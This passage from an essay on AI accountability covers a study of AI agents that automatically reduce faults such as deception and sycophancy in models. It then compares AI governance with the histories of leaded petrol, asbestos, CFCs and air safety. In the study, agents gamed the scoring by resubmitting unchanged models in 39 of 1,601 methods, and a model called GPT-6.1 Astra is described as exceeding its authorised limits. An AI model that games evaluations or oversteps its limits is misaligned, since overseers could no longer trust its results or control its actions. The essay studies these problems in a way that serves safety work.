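of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. A geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so a method that failed to improve one test got no credit for the others. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

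For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic's own summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But a fault described as "mitigated" can still be far from solved. In a set of extra runs on sycophancy, even the complete set-up closed less than 30% of the gap.

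The comparison is rather unfair to the 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method and no chance to revise it after seeing how it performed. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Cost may matter more for the future, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

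In the experiment closest to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But this was a single early trial, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit.

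These results may not extend to the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because failing to stay within authorised limits during a long job was not one of the ten faults. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only during work that lasts days, which would leave time for far fewer attempts. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. If nobody has noticed a fault yet, the agents have no test to improve on.

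*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that on tasks where people can't easily tell whether an answer is right, automated research could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this danger by choosing faults with ready-made tests. Even so, they caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance.

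The study suggests that the speed of feedback matters more than whether a problem is technical. Agents can now reduce a fault within days when there are good tests for it. When a fault appears rarely, or only in real use, engineers are somewhat like Rittel and Webber's planners, who learn what they have built after people are living with it.

### Lead, asbestos, the ozone layer and air travel

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. Midgley's team knew that alcohol also prevented knocking, but General Motors could not patent it as easily. In 1926 a federal committee found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, and for the next forty years the industry paid for most of the research on whether it was safe.

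The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, though cuts in other sources of lead contributed. A new technology, the catalytic converter, had helped to change the politics. Carmakers were fitting converters to meet rules on other pollutants, and they needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins converters.

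Britain took nearly as long to ban asbestos. Its factory inspectors reported in 1930 that about a quarter of the asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs. Britain introduced dust controls the following year but banned the last type of asbestos only in 1999. The cancers asbestos causes usually appear decades after exposure, when a victim may struggle to show which employer or product was to blame. Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it.

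Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, and every country eventually joined.

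| Hazard | Strong warning | End of the use in question | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol for cars, worldwide | 1924 | 2021 | 97 |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1930 | 1999 | 69 |
| CFC production, worldwide, apart from small exemptions | 1974 | 2010 | 36 |

Several conditions favoured the ozone treaty. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay for the change. With leaded petrol, the people harmed were scattered and mostly unaware of the harm, while the companies that profited controlled much of the evidence.

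Air travel is the best example of institutions that keep working. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, a rate about 39 times lower. Crashes are conspicuous, investigators can usually recover the flight recorders, and airlines that frighten passengers lose money. Engineering and regulation advanced together. After a TWA crash in 1974, the FAA gave airlines about a year to fit large aircraft with a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The device already existed, but few airlines had bought it. Keeping air travel safe still takes constant work. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had left much of the safety certification to Boeing's own staff.

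These cases were chosen because they are famous, not at random, so they can't show how often institutions succeed, but they suggest what to look for. As with CFCs, only a few companies make the most advanced models. As with lead, those companies hold most of the evidence, and many victims may never learn what harmed them. AI also lacks the ready substitute that made the ozone treaty easier, because nobody can yet offer a model with all of GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence and none of its tendency to exceed its limits. Regulators also had decades to study lead and asbestos, which stayed the same, whereas developers replace their models every few months.

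### Whether the two can be ranked

Both science and law were needed to stop a later rise in CFC emissions. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Nobody would have known about the cheating without the air samples, but the scientists alone could only have published their findings. The treaty gave other governments grounds to complain, China took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

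AI accountability similarly depends on technical and non-technical measures together. A court needs logs to trace what an agent did, and a company needs a reason to keep them. Technical gaps also help to explain some weak laws. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, partly because there is no accepted test of whether a model is safe enough. Bad incentives also make technical problems harder. A company racing its rivals has less time to investigate a strange result, and Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

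Preventing an accident takes both a working safeguard and a company that uses it, so the two rates multiply, as those of the four steps to accountability do. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of a certain kind of accident wherever companies use it, and 20% of companies do. It then prevents

0.9 × 0.2 = 18%

of those accidents, if the companies that use it would otherwise have had their fair share of them. Making the safeguard perfect would raise this to 20%, while persuading twice as many companies to use it would raise it to 36%. If the two figures were the other way round, with 90% of companies using a safeguard that stops only 20% of accidents, research would do far more good than persuasion.

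The linen case resembles the first example, because engineers have known for decades how to restrict a login. Keeping a highly capable agent within its limits resembles the second, because OpenAI wanted a safeguard for GPT-6.1 Astra but had none that worked well enough. A general ranking of human and technical problems would hide this difference. It would also be little help in deciding where to spend the next million dollars, because that depends on how much each kind of improvement costs and how much harm it would prevent.
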